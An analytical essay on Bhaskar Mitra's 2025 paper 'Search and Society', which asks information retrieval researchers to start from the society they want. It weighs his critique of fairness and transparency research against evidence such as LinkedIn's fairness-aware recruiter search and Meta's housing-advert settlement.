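# Bhaskar Mitra's "Search and Society: Reimagining Information Access for Radical Futures"

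## The paper and the research field it addresses

*Search and Society: Reimagining Information Access for Radical Futures* (2025) is a perspective paper by Bhaskar Mitra, a computer scientist who worked at Microsoft Research in Montréal when it appeared. It is about information retrieval (IR), the field of computing that designs and studies systems for finding information, such as search engines and recommender systems. Mitra thinks that IR researchers have fallen into repairing the harms of each new technology after it arrives, and that they should start from the kind of society they want their systems to serve. As is usual for a perspective paper, it presents no experiment, new dataset or theorem. Mitra argues from other people's studies and occasionally from what he has seen in industry, so the strength of his case depends on his reasoning and the work he cites.

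### Why a ranking is a choice

A search engine helps a person find what they want in a collection of items, such as web pages, songs or job adverts. It has little information to work from, only a few keywords or, in a recommender system, the person's earlier clicks. It uses this to estimate how relevant each item is to the person's need, then sorts the items by that estimate and shows the top of the list. Researchers usually test such systems on a fixed collection, with a fixed set of needs and fixed judgements about which items are relevant to each need (Mitra, 2026, *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*).

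Someone has to decide what counts as relevant, which signals indicate it, and which of two equally good answers to a query comes first. The order matters because people rarely look far down the results. MacFarlane, Missaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Sender vs Recipient Orientated Information Systems Revisited*, cite two studies of search logs from the late 1990s, in which 58% of Excite users viewed only the first page of results and about 85% of AltaVista users inspected a single screen per query. An item's exposure is the attention it can expect to receive because of where a system ranks it, and exposure can turn into income for a website, applicants for a job or votes for a candidate. MacFarlane and colleagues also describe a double-blind experiment from 2013 in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed groups of people differently ordered search results. Preferences moved towards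 the candidates whom the ranking favoured, and 75% of the participants were unaware of the manipulation. The experiment is evidence that the order of results can influence people's preferences, but not that a search company has ever ordered results for that purpose.

Citing Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression*, Mitra argues that information retrieval (IR) systems are "not neutral tools for lookup". He uses Kate Crawford's distinction between representational harms, which demean a group of people or fail to represent them, and allocative harms, which give them less of something valuable. His example of a representational harm is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-identifying first names disproportionately brought up adverts for arrest records. Such adverts can lead an employer who looks up an applicant to suspect an arrest that never happened. For allocative harm,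 he points to a 2014 study by Amit Datta and colleagues in which women saw adverts for lower-paid jobs, which can keep them from hearing about better-paid ones and applying.

Both examples come from advertising, where advertisers' targeting and bids also affect who sees what, so neither isolates the effect of relevance ranking, which IR researchers mostly work on. Mitra also mentions cases closer to relevance ranking, including racist stereotypes in autocomplete suggestions and the under-representation of women in image search results for occupations.

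Mitra names four parties with a stake in these choices and gives each a set of needs. The last column of the table summarizes his account of how IR researchers have treated them.

| Party | Needs | Place in IR research so far |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Informed citizens, reliable health information, social justice | Mostly a matter of limiting harm |
| Consumers (the people searching) | Relevance, efficiency, personalisation | The main concern, in universities and in industry |
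| Producers (publishers, artists, websites) | Brand exposure, traffic, income from content | Some work on fairness between producers, little on the power that system owners hold over them |
| System owners (the companies or institutions in control) | Revenue, market share, brand | Decisive in industry, a lesser concern in academic work |

Mitra arranges the four parties in a pyramid, with society at the base and system owners at the tip. He modelled it on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and on the way of life of the Siksika, a Blackfoot people. He holds that no party's needs should override those of society, and that the owners' needs should come last. This ordering is a moral position that can't be derived from search logs, and it doesn't resolve the harder problem that people disagree about what society needs. Mitra acknowledges this, writing that the field has yet to develop frameworks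 for weighing societal needs against the others.

### From Belkin and Robertson to the fairness agenda

The information scientists Nicholas Belkin and Stephen Robertson raised this worry in 1976, in a paper on the ethical and political implications of theoretical research in their field. As MacFarlane and colleagues reconstruct the argument, whoever controls the channel between a sender and a recipient can run it in the interest of either. To serve recipients well, researchers have to study what recipients know before they ask for information and what they know afterwards. But the same findings would help senders shape messages for their own purposes, such as advertising and political propaganda. Belkin and Robertson asked whether anyone should do research that gives sender-controlled systems a theoretical foundation at all, and compared their colleagues' position with that of nuclear physicists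 and geneticists. They hoped that sender-controlled and recipient-controlled systems would prove different enough to prevent misuse, but they had little confidence in this, writing that "if the possibility for malign application exists, it will be realized".

Belkin and Robertson's remedy, in a passage that Mitra quotes at length in 2026, is that information science must be "self-consciously based upon a social ideology" and its researchers must be willing to limit their inquiry in the public interest. They also argue that a field has to work out its position before the conflicting demands arrive, because otherwise its members may not recognise the conflict until it is too late.

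Few of their colleagues took this up. Capurro (1985), in *Moral Issues in Information Science*, reports that Kostrewski and Oppenheim (1980) counted the question of what research nobody should attempt among the field's ethical problems. Capurro agreed that the point deserved weight, because a science concerned with the use of information must observe how people behave, but found that such ethical questions still had little prominence in the literature. Meanwhile, ranking models, including one that Robertson published with Karen Spärck Jones in 1976, let software replace the human information scientist whom Belkin and Robertson had pictured between sender and recipient. MacFarlane and colleagues judge that Belkin and Robertson's 1976 fears have come true in platforms that are funded by advertising and learn from every query and click.

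In 2018, sixty invited researchers met in Lorne, Australia, for the third Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval (SWIRL) to discuss where the field should go. *Research Frontiers in Information Retrieval* (Culpepper, Diaz and Smucker, 2018) gives an idea of their priorities. When the organisers asked in advance for important topics, 15 people named conversational search and five named "responsible IR". Asked what earlier workshops had failed to foresee, 24 participants answered neural networks and eight answered search bias. Fairness still received one of the six opening talks and one of the eight focus groups, under the heading of fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency (FACT). The broader impact of IR systems on society became one of two minor themes. Ethics thus entered the agenda as a separate research area alongside efficiency and evaluation, and Mitra later sets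 out to undo this separation.

A year later a workshop at SIGIR, the field's main conference, added safety to the list. In its report, *FACTS-IR* (2019), Alexandra Olteanu and colleagues say the aim was an actionable research agenda, useful to funders as well as researchers. Publications multiplied, though the growth had other causes too. A review by Nolwenn Bernard and Krisztian Balog, which Mitra cites, dates the rise to the years after 2016 and finds that fairness and transparency were the most studied topics. The workshops seem to have given a name and a programme to work that was already under way. Writing in 2026, Mitra calls this the "first wave" of research on IR and society and, despite his objections to it, credits it with bringing him into the subject.

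### The thesis and the three calls

Mitra argues that information retrieval (IR) researchers should decide what to build based on the society they hope to bring about. At present, he argues, they wait for a new technology, look for its harms and design fairness or transparency measures against them. In doing so, they accept the values and commercial incentives behind the technology and the assumption that it should exist. He wants them to state openly which futures their work would serve (shared visions he calls sociotechnical imaginaries) and explain how the research is supposed to lead there (a theory of change). They should work this out with scholars from other fields, legal experts, activists and artists. He believes everyone in IR should take part, including people who have never published on ethics.

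Belkin and Robertson asked for something similar, and Mitra says he largely agrees with them. But they wanted the field to adopt a social ideology, whereas he rejects any single "universal" ideology and asks for room for diverse visions. "Universal" is his word, however. In the 1976 passage he quotes, they write of "a social ideology" and "a concept of the public interest" but do not claim that either holds everywhere.

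Mitra's pluralism also has limits, which have narrowed over time. In the first version of the paper, Mitra (2024) asked the field to adopt "pluralistic values". The 2025 version changes this to "pluralistic humanistic and emancipatory values", and both versions add that not all imagined futures are equal. By 2026 Mitra had moved partway back towards Belkin and Robertson. He now wants a shared position on what societal good is and, following the critical theorist Christian Fuchs, a single critical approach to the study of information instead of several coexisting frames. The plurality of the 2025 paper is best understood as room for disagreement among people who already oppose oppression. It leaves little room for someone who thinks commercial competition serves the public well enough.

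Three calls follow from the thesis, and Mitra addresses them to the research community as a whole:

- Researchers should nurture digital spaces where radical projects for emancipation, equity and justice can take shape.
- They should experiment with new approaches to information access that draw on other disciplines. One of his ideas is a results page on which searchers talk to each other and add context to what they find, as an alternative to centralised moderation.
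- They should make sure that the tools they produce do not uphold systems of oppression or contribute to other systemic harms.

The demand about tools is the hardest to meet, because a researcher who publishes a ranking method cannot control who adopts it. Belkin and Robertson had recognized this difficulty and were prepared to leave some research undone. Mitra made the demand stricter in revision. In 2024 he asked only that tools not "cause" other systemic harms, but in the final text they must not "contribute towards" them. In 2025 he raised the possibility that some technologies should be dismantled instead of made fairer. The 2026 article goes further and proposes red lines, for instance against IR research on AI-generated advertising whose core purpose is to manipulate opinion at scale.

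### From preprint to journal article

The first version of *Search and Society* appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 26 March 2024. Mitra submitted the paper to the open-access journal *Information Retrieval Research* (IRRJ) that October and revised it in March 2025. That same month, the preprint reached its fourth version and the journal published the article in volume 1, pages 47 to 92. The argument takes up about twenty of those pages, and the references begin on page 67.

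The abstract changed more than the thesis did. Mitra opened the 2024 abstract by stating that IR technologies and research were "undergoing transformative changes", and he urged the community to take this "opportunity" to put societal needs at the centre and to stop separating ethics research from everything else. These changes came largely from large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text that can generate answers, summaries and judgements. The final abstract drops both sentences and begins with the statement that IR research "must understand and contend with the social implications" of its technology. This sentence originally appeared several paragraphs into the first introduction, where Mitra used it to lead up to Belkin and Robertson. He still argues in the article that the changes are an opportunity, but he does so in section 4, after the criticism and the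 proposals, whereas in the 2024 introduction he made this argument directly after the thesis.

This is an improvement, because an argument based on a lasting responsibility still holds after the excitement over a particular technology passes. The final abstract also adds disciplines to learn from, including human-computer interaction, media studies and design. However, its commitment to collaboration is weaker. The first abstract said that researchers should develop their visions of the future jointly with social scientists, legal scholars, activists and artists, while the final one says only that such people must inform those visions. The stronger wording remains in the introduction. Both abstracts have the same central sentences on setting the agenda proactively and on stating imaginaries and theories of change.

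### The author

Mitra came to these questions from research on neural ranking, a central technical topic in the field, which uses neural networks to estimate how relevant a document is to a query. By an estimate in his earlier work, nearly four out of five papers at the 2020 SIGIR conference had to do with deep learning. He co-authored MS MARCO, a dataset that researchers widely use to compare neural ranking models. According to the biography in Mitra, Mckay and colleagues (2026), *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)*, he also helped run its ranking leaderboards and, from 2019 to 2023, the Deep Learning Track at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where research groups test their systems on shared tasks. SIGIR gave him two early-career awards in 2024, for research and for community engagement.

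He has also worked on fairness in ranking. In 2020 he and four colleagues, including Fernando Diaz, one of the SWIRL organisers, published a method for evaluating rankings by expected exposure, which checks whether equally relevant items can expect equal attention. Some of his criticism therefore falls on benchmarks and measures he helped to create, which makes it harder to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding. However, in a statement at the end of the 2025 article, Mitra discloses that he works at a large technology company in the global north and says he means to challenge Big Tech's view of technology. He left Microsoft later that year.

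## Why the paper finds fairness and transparency research insufficient

Much of the fairness research that Mitra criticises concerns exposure, including a method he helped to devise. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) based the method on a principle they call equal expected exposure, which holds that items equally relevant to a given information need should receive equal exposure on average. This supplements the older rule that more relevant items come before less relevant ones.

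### Equal exposure for equal relevance

In an invented example, two items are equally relevant to a query, and half of all searchers stop after the first result, so the first position is worth 1 unit of exposure and the second 0.5. A search engine that always returns the same order gives one item twice the exposure of the other, although neither deserves more. If the engine alternates between the two orders, each item averages (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

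Diaz and colleagues score a system by its distance from this ideal, squaring the difference between each item's actual and target exposure and adding up the results. The fixed order scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and the alternating order scores 0. No fixed order can reach the ideal when items are equally relevant, so they want search engines to draw each ranking at random from a range of good ones. In the example, the searcher loses nothing. But real systems can only estimate relevance, and in experiments Diaz and colleagues found that the more a system shuffles, the more evenly it spreads exposure, but the less of that exposure goes to relevant items.

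### Two articles on the civil rights movement

In June 2026 Mitra tested the principle on two articles relevant to the US civil rights movement, one anti-racist and the other white supremacist. If assessors judge by topic alone, the articles tie and each should get an exposure of 0.75. Mitra thinks it obvious that they don't deserve equal exposure.

Mitra uses the term "algorithmic bothsidism" for the error of treating opposed political positions as if they had equal merit and so deserved equal exposure. In the 2025 article, he gives the example of Morik and colleagues (2020), who used exposure across the political spectrum as a motivating scenario for fair ranking. He objects that this reduces complicated ideologies to points on a line from left to right and treats the ends of the line as fixed, when the range of acceptable opinion keeps moving. He also thinks that asking system owners to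 even out political exposure makes it seem normal for them to have so much influence over public debate.

This criticism fits studies that prescribe equal exposure better than studies that only measure whether exposure is equal. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, cite research showing that X's recommender system disproportionately amplifies right-leaning political content. Anyone who suspects an owner of biasing a platform needs measurements like this.

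The measure itself can also handle the civil rights case. Diaz and colleagues allow for grades of relevance, so if assessors give the anti-racist article a higher grade, the targets become 1 and 0.5, and a fixed order with that article on top scores perfectly. They also accept that a different target may be more appropriate where the usual one would give too little exposure to, for example, authors from under-represented groups. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) lets the target follow "some desirable principle" and gives equal expected exposure as one example. The case shows a problem with the habit of grading articles by topic and leaving other criteria undecided.

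The obvious objection to Mitra is that someone must judge the merit of articles, since even a search engine not designed to assess merit puts one article first. Mitra replies that the platform should not be the judge, because owners who built their own idea of societal value into relevance scores would become gatekeepers of acceptable speech. He wants platforms to give communities room to deliberate and negotiate over these questions, with an understanding of which groups dominate others.

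This answers who should judge, but not how. A search engine has to return something while the community is still deliberating, and some communities would choose the white supremacist article. Mitra guards against that choice by asking that deliberation start from an analysis of oppression, but this settles part of the question before anyone deliberates.

### What reaches real products

In the 2025 article, Mitra says there is little published evidence on whether fairness research changes real systems, and he considers two explanations without choosing between them. Companies may use the methods but not say so, to keep details from competitors and people who would game the system. Or they may hardly use them, either because industry lags behind research or because researchers have made assumptions that don't hold in deployed systems.

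By 2026 Mitra is less cautious, and finds it "unsurprising" that there is little evidence of dominant search platforms making meaningful use of this research. Without societal impact, he continues, the main outcome seems to be that researchers have convinced themselves of their own altruism and "ethics-wash" the industry. He treats missing evidence as a sign that the research had no effect, even though he earlier pointed out that companies have reasons to keep quiet.

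Some evidence predates Mitra's paper. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a change to the tool recruiters use to search for candidates on LinkedIn. For each search, the system calculates the shares of women and men among the matching candidates. It then fills the list from the top, drawing on whichever gender has fallen behind so that these shares hold at every point. In 2018 LinkedIn ran a three-week experiment with hundreds of thousands of recruiters and showed the adjusted lists to a randomly chosen half. The proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%, with no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or candidates accepted. LinkedIn then introduced the adjustment for all users of the product worldwide.

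That is a live experiment of the kind Mitra finds missing, although recruiter search is a narrower setting than the dominant search platforms he has in mind. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) later checked the system from outside in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, collecting rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 queries. Gender gaps had nearly disappeared by about the 75th place, and the researchers concluded that LinkedIn probably does adjust for demographics. But in the first 25 places, women fell short of their share of the candidate pool in nearly every search they could analyse. Women also dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 from day to day more often than men. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since nobody can divide three places equally between two groups, but a gap remained after the researchers corrected for this. The adjustment seems to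 work least well at the top of the rankings, which matters most because recruiters start there.

The audit also supports Mitra's complaint about access. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company had said it would explore audits by vetted outside experts. Behzad and colleagues worked without its permission, through a cheaper recruiter account that limited them to 2,000 candidates a day. They had to guess gender from first names, and their queries may not resemble those of real recruiters.

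Meta adopted a fairness measure under legal pressure. The 2022 settlement of *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a Justice Department case over housing adverts, required the company to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. Meta also built a system to correct discriminatory delivery of the adverts. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it and Meta had agreed on compliance targets and that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. An independent reviewer, Guidehouse, verified that Meta met the targets for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity between May and August 2024. Mitra argues that researchers have no power to make companies deploy their methods. The state had that power over Meta, but it also needed a measure of disparity to enforce.

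Interviews help to explain why academic fairness methods aren't used more widely. In 2022 Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at seven large technology companies. All of them said their company had a fairness team, and in a typical project they devised more than five new fairness measures. But they generally didn't draw on academic research. They found its measures hard to adapt and designed for a handful of groups, when their own systems might involve thousands, and one had no time to read the literature seriously. Most could decide for themselves whether to follow the fairness team's advice. Eleven people can't represent an industry, but their accounts fit Mitra's suspicion that researchers rely on assumptions that don't suit deployed systems.

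Academics could test those assumptions on search logs, the records of what people searched for and clicked. Mitra knows of very few fairness studies that do so and cites three. He blames lack of access and says the shortage is much worse in fairness than in other areas such as ranking, though he gives no count for this. He adds from experience that logs can mislead, because companies often know the demographics only of signed-in users. These users tend to be more loyal and more satisfied, so an audit of them may understate unfairness. LinkedIn has a similar problem, since only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) judged that sample too sparse and self-selected for general use.

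### Categories, data collection and trust

Fairness researchers usually record race or gender as a single variable with a few possible values and then try to equalise results across the groups. Mitra, citing Hanna and colleagues (2020), objects that these categories are socially constructed and have several dimensions. A method that treats groups as interchangeable leaves out the history that disadvantaged one of them, so it can equalise results without addressing the injustice.

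The audits support the worry about crude categories. LinkedIn's 2023 case study covers only binary gender. Behzad and colleagues do the same and acknowledge the limitation. They used software that guesses race from names, but its labels matched those of human annotators only 65.5% of the time, so the researchers reduced four categories to "White" and "Other".

Without categories, however, nobody can see the disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a semi-automated hiring system at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of the rate of men, though this estimate is uncertain because there were only 285 non-binary candidates. A study limited to men and women would have missed this disparity and reported that the gender gap in shortlisting had narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

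Finer categories need more data, and Mitra also objects to the data collection that fairness work encourages. To compare groups, a company must know or estimate who belongs to them, which gives it a reason to collect sensitive information about people who already face surveillance. A government could then use the database to target them. Osoba and colleagues accept that these risks exist and are greatest for the people the measurement is meant to protect.

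They try to avoid them by measuring bias without keeping a list of members' race. Their system uses surnames, locations and US census tables to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups. One team at LinkedIn holds these probabilities and another holds the ranking results. The system matches the two sets of records in encrypted form, decrypts only group-level statistics and deletes the individual data. Osoba and colleagues found low bias in two live ranking systems this way, though they warn that uncertain estimates can make real gaps look smaller. A fairness audit therefore doesn't need a permanent record of people's race, but the public still has to trust LinkedIn, which employs both teams, and a less careful company could make the same estimates and keep them.

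Mitra also criticizes transparency research that has systems explain themselves so that users will trust them more. A system may not deserve that trust, and Mitra suggests that explanations could give people a false sense of safety and distract them from how it watches and manipulates them. He prefers transparency that reveals who holds power and helps others to challenge it. This is a sound warning about one motive for the research, but he offers no experiment showing that explanations have these effects. In 2025 he attributes the trust-building motive to "some works", but in 2026 he broadens the criticism, saying that transparency research in IR is "largely predicated" on it.

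Some of Mitra's own work has a different purpose. In *Bias and Beyond*, a 2024 talk, he describes a method for finding the search queries that expose a given document most prominently. People could use it to learn when a search engine shows others something about them. Transparency could also help the agency in the Barcelona case, which lacks key information about how its supplier's software matches candidates to jobs. Explanations aimed at winning over jobseekers would not help the agency hold the supplier to account.

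Mitra's suggestion that some systems should be dismantled follows from his complaint that fairness researchers take a system's existence for granted. A fairness score can't test that assumption, because a tool for tracking political dissidents would score well if it worked equally well on every ethnic group. The argument is valid, but it doesn't count against fairness work on systems that most people want to keep, such as job search, and Mitra gives no general test for deciding which systems to dismantle.

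Fairness researchers can accept many of these criticisms and still defend their work. Their measures can serve different ideas of merit. At least one of their methods changed a widely used product without detectable harm to its users, and outsiders have used similar measures to find where that product falls short. Researchers can also begin this work before everyone agrees on what a good society looks like. Mitra wrote in 2025 that his criticism is not "an argument for doing less of this kind of work", but he warns researchers not to assume that a narrow fairness result does any practical good.

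### The liberal and critical frames

In *Bias and Beyond*, Mitra presented his own exposure measures and then asked whether anyone could use them in practice and whether researchers were mistaking problems of power for problems of bias. His June 2026 article, *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, develops these doubts into a contrast between two frames, each with its own goals, methods and values.

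Researchers working in what Mitra calls the liberal frame try to build good systems, meaning fair, transparent, confidential and sustainable ones, mainly through algorithms. He associates this frame with individual rights, free speech and market economies, although he says people sometimes present it as apolitical. In the critical frame, researchers aim for a good society, by which he means one without domination. They may still repair systems, but they may also refuse to build them, create alternatives or help organise political movements. He borrows his ideal from Fuchs, who calls for a classless, cooperative and participatory democracy. That is a much more specific commitment than opposing discrimination, and many people who want fair search engines would not share it.

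Some of this change is already visible. Mitra (2025) reports in *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* that the "IR-for-Good" track of a 2026 European conference shifted its list of topics from system attributes such as fairness and accessibility towards outcomes such as racial and disability justice.

In the liberal frame, a researcher studying LinkedIn's recruiter search, for example, would ask whether women appear in proportion to their share of qualified candidates. In the critical frame, the researcher would also ask who decides what "qualified" means, why outsiders can't inspect the system, and whether one company should have this much influence over hiring.

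Mitra acknowledges that the division is rough and that much fairness research has roots in critical scholarship. He also understands the appeal of the liberal frame, which lets researchers with very different politics start work without first agreeing on what a good society is. After trying this approach for several years, he considers it self-defeating. He argues that if researchers don't state their social goals, powerful companies will adopt words like "fairness" and strip them of anything that threatens the companies' position.

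The LinkedIn and Meta cases are partial evidence against that prediction, because each company changed a live product in a way that others could measure. They don't refute it, since neither change reduced the company's control over its platform. But the critical frame also needs evidence of results, and Mitra does not yet supply it. To find out whether a worker-owned alternative to LinkedIn helped more women into jobs, a researcher would still have to count those women, using categories and personal data that raise the same problems.

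## Stating the future that research should serve

Mitra's call for researchers to state a goal for society and a route to it rests on two borrowed concepts.

### Where to go and how to get there

The paper calls the goal a sociotechnical imaginary, a term from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the relations between science and politics. Mitra quotes their definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that advances in science and technology make attainable. A vision meets this definition only if a group shares it, institutions sustain it, and someone acts it out in public, for example in speeches or funding programmes.

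*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on corporate authority over artificial general intelligence, gives the example of a 2024 essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". According to the paper, this apparent forecast is a moral claim that presents whoever builds that future as acting for humanity and not for a firm.

By Jasanoff and Kim's definition, a vision that one researcher describes in an article is only a proposal for an imaginary. It becomes an imaginary if a community adopts it, which may be why Mitra insists that community building is part of the research.

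In a theory of change, a group states its long-term goal and works backwards to what must happen first. Suppose the goal is for people to find reliable health information without anyone tracking their searches. The group might conclude that researchers must devise a ranking method that works without click records, a public body must agree to run it, someone must pay for the servers, and people must switch to it. Any of these steps can fail. Mitra wants the steps written down so that other people can test the assumptions, argue about the goal and measure progress.

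### How unstated visions steer research

Mitra thinks researchers follow visions of the future even when nobody states them. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) argues that this is true of technological research in general, and that such visions influence which problems seem urgent and which lines of work look promising.

An IR researcher might assume that one company will hold an index of the whole web and record what everyone clicks. Getting more out of click records then counts as progress, and working without them seems like a disadvantage. Because the assumption is unstated, nobody has to defend it. In his 2026 article, Mitra suggests that even work on data structures for indexes, which seems remote from politics, may conceal assumptions about central control of platforms.

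This is plausible but hard to prove. Researchers may use click records just because they work, and Mitra doesn't show what the field would have studied under a different vision. Stating a vision also doesn't make it a good one, as Altman's essay shows. The benefit comes from letting others challenge the vision and from including a plan for reaching it that they can check.

For alternative visions Mitra turns to neighbouring fields, above all human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers:

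- Feminist researchers such as Shaowen Bardzell use feminist theory both to criticise existing designs and to generate new ones.
- Decolonial researchers reject the idea that one set of design methods suits every culture. Syed Mustafa Ali also wants computing to deal with past injustice and reparations.
- Abolitionists want to dismantle prisons, policing and surveillance and create other institutions that keep people safe. In computing, this means opposing technology for surveillance, imprisonment and war.
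- Post-capitalist researchers imagine societies that capital no longer organises, including some in which people no longer have to work.

Mitra wants IR researchers to draw on this work for questions that expose assumptions and for pictures of a different society to design for. He doesn't claim that the work has succeeded, and he writes that some evidence suggests it hasn't. He cites a 2020 study by Shruthi Sai Chivukula and Colin Gray of how later papers cited Bardzell's work on feminist HCI. He recommends these traditions as sources of ideas, but he considers how values can inform computing research an open question.

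### A health query and the ranking of needs

Mitra's pyramid of needs, with society at the base and system owners at the tip, is his most general guide to choosing between designs. An invented example shows how far it goes. Someone with high blood pressure searches for "lower blood pressure without tablets", and four interests conflict:

- The search company can sell the top of the page to a firm that makes supplements.
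- A health website wants the person to visit, because it earns its money from adverts on its own pages.
- The searcher wants an answer in one sentence.
- The public needs reliable information, in this case that diet and exercise can help but that people shouldn't stop taking prescribed tablets without talking to a doctor.

The ranking settles some of this. If the advert implies that supplements can replace the tablets, the company's revenue can't justify showing it. A one-sentence answer that leaves out the warning is also unacceptable, because speed matters less than the need for reliable health information. The page should carry the warning even if some people find it tiresome and go elsewhere.

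The conflict between the searcher and the website is harder to resolve. A good summary on the results page saves the searcher time, but the website loses a visit. Mitra places searchers' needs closer to the base of his diagram than producers' needs, but in the text he mentions the two together and says only that owners come after both. Society's needs could also favour the summary today but the website over a decade. If the website pays its medical writers out of advertising, lost visits may leave the public with less reliable information in a few years.

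Mitra doesn't say how important a societal need must be to take priority. He writes that other needs should not "override" society's, which suggests that even a small public benefit outranks a large harm to the searcher. A health agency might want records of symptom searches to detect an outbreak early, and on a strict reading the search company should hand them over. Mitra would surely object, since he regards surveillance as a harm to society. But then two societal needs conflict, and the pyramid doesn't rank them because it puts both in the same layer.

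The largest gap concerns who decides what society needs. Doctors, a health ministry, patients' groups and people who distrust all three can each claim to speak for the public. A government that wanted to hide an outbreak could cite the ranking and argue that calm is a societal need. Mitra proposes community deliberation but gives no procedure for settling such disputes.

Trippas, Culpepper and colleagues (2025), in *Report from the 4th Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne*, suggest creating spaces where the community can contest and negotiate the trade-offs between the same four parties, and ask for research on how to govern platforms. Negotiation would let a publisher win a concession from searchers or the public, which Mitra's fixed order does not allow, so it handles cases like the health website better. However, the party with the most money and data usually does well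 in a negotiation, and Mitra's fixed order guards against that.

### Examples of what researchers might build or refuse

Mitra also sketches several systems and practices that his approach might lead to. For example, image searches for occupations show too few women and people of colour, and the usual remedy is to rebalance the pictures. Mitra would instead let feminist, queer and anti-racist scholars, activists and artists use part of the results page to teach the history behind the imbalance. In 2026 he applies this idea to the query "CEO" and says the choice between the two approaches depends on whether researchers want to defend the system against accusations of bias or support social justice.

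The contrast is too sharp, because a page could offer both the history and a fairer range of faces. Someone who needs a photograph for a presentation may ignore the history but still see the fairer range. Mitra has no evidence on which remedy changes more minds, so the two are worth testing against each other. In practice, the page's owner would also have to give up space and accept lessons that might criticise them.

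Mitra suggests a results page on which searchers talk to each other, as an alternative to centralised moderation. In ordinary conversational search, a person talks to the system. Mitra's page might suit a disputed news story that thousands of people look up on the same day. It would suit the blood pressure query less well, because many people don't want strangers to know about their health, and a supplement seller could pose as a satisfied patient. Someone would have to remove such posts, and central moderation would return unless the searchers could do this themselves.

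Mitra also suggests decentralised and federated search, in which independent operators run parts of a system and exchange queries and results. No single owner could then change every ranking at once. People are already working on something similar. *Report on the 48th European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR 2026)* (Anand, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes a talk about OpenWebSearch.eu in which Djoerd Hiemstra asked the audience to imagine a search engine assembled from parts that many institutions provide under public standards. Such a design spreads power, but it doesn't determine what the operators value, and some could run their part badly or use it for propaganda.

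The abolitionist proposal is the most demanding. Mitra writes that researchers must ensure that nobody can use their technologies for surveillance, military or carceral purposes. A researcher can refuse a military contract but can't control who adopts a published method, a problem that Mitra's call about tools also faces. Design choices still make some difference. For example, police can't get a person's search history from a search engine that never recorded it.

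Mitra presents all of these "as examples, not our recommendation for specific research questions", and wants the real agenda to come from participatory processes. In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* he again declines to describe any particular future and says the field first needs spaces to imagine futures together. This fits his view that a few experts shouldn't choose for everyone. But it means that a paper about stating visions and the routes to them contains no complete example of a vision and its route. He doesn't explain for any of the examples who would pay for it, who would adopt it and what might go wrong.

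### How much disagreement the approach allows

In 2025, Mitra welcomes diverse visions of the future but warns that this does not mean "uncritical acceptance of all possible futures as equally valid or desirable". He is wary of any future that further concentrates wealth and power, and he rejects what he calls harmful Silicon Valley ideologies. In 2026 he goes further, calling for a single critical approach with nondomination, meaning that no group rules over others, as the field's shared goal.

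Treating nondomination as a minimum that every vision must meet can reconcile the two positions. A search engine run by public libraries and one owned by its workers are different futures, and both could meet that minimum. A company that sells private, advert-free search by subscription is a harder case. In 2025 a supporter could argue that it frees people from surveillance and advertising. By 2026 the critical frame is explicitly anti-capitalist, and Mitra lists public services and cooperatives as alternatives to for-profit systems, so the company looks like part of the problem.

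The two articles therefore agree fairly well about which futures to reject, but differ on how much disagreement the field should keep. In the 2025 article, Mitra quotes Jasanoff and Kim's observation that different imaginaries can coexist in tension or in productive exchange, which a researcher who prefers the liberal frame could read as an invitation. In the 2026 article, he hopes the field will outgrow that researcher's view. He adds that nobody can prescribe the change from the top down, so he means to persuade people rather than expel them.

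A related objection is that Mitra warns against approaches to AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act on human values) that presuppose universal values, yet relies on such values himself when he calls for universal emancipation. He could answer that nondomination only limits who may rule over whom and leaves people free to choose everything else. But if a community chose hierarchy for itself, for instance by asking its clergy to filter its search results, Mitra would have to overrule the community or accept a form of domination.

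Trippas and colleagues list several risks of making values explicit. Researchers who limit themselves to methods that fit their values may build less effective systems and find it harder to publish. Colleagues who regard their work as neutral may distance themselves, and companies with other values may stop sharing datasets and offering internships. Stating values could also become a bureaucratic burden. Universally acceptable values are hard to define, and a field that tries to define them may exclude some research topics. Trippas and colleagues do not attribute these risks to a group of critics, and neither they nor Anand and colleagues name anyone who opposes Mitra's paper.

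Mitra wants red lines, so excluding some topics is part of his purpose. The risk of bureaucracy is more awkward for him, because his main practical reform so far is to ask authors to add a section to their papers.

### Uptake beyond passing citations

At the end of the 2025 article, Mitra says he would consider it a failure if later IR papers cited it only "as a passing remark on social responsibility". Taken literally, this test is easy to pass, because one paper that makes real use of the idea is enough. It is more informative to ask who has used the idea and whether Mitra was involved in their work.

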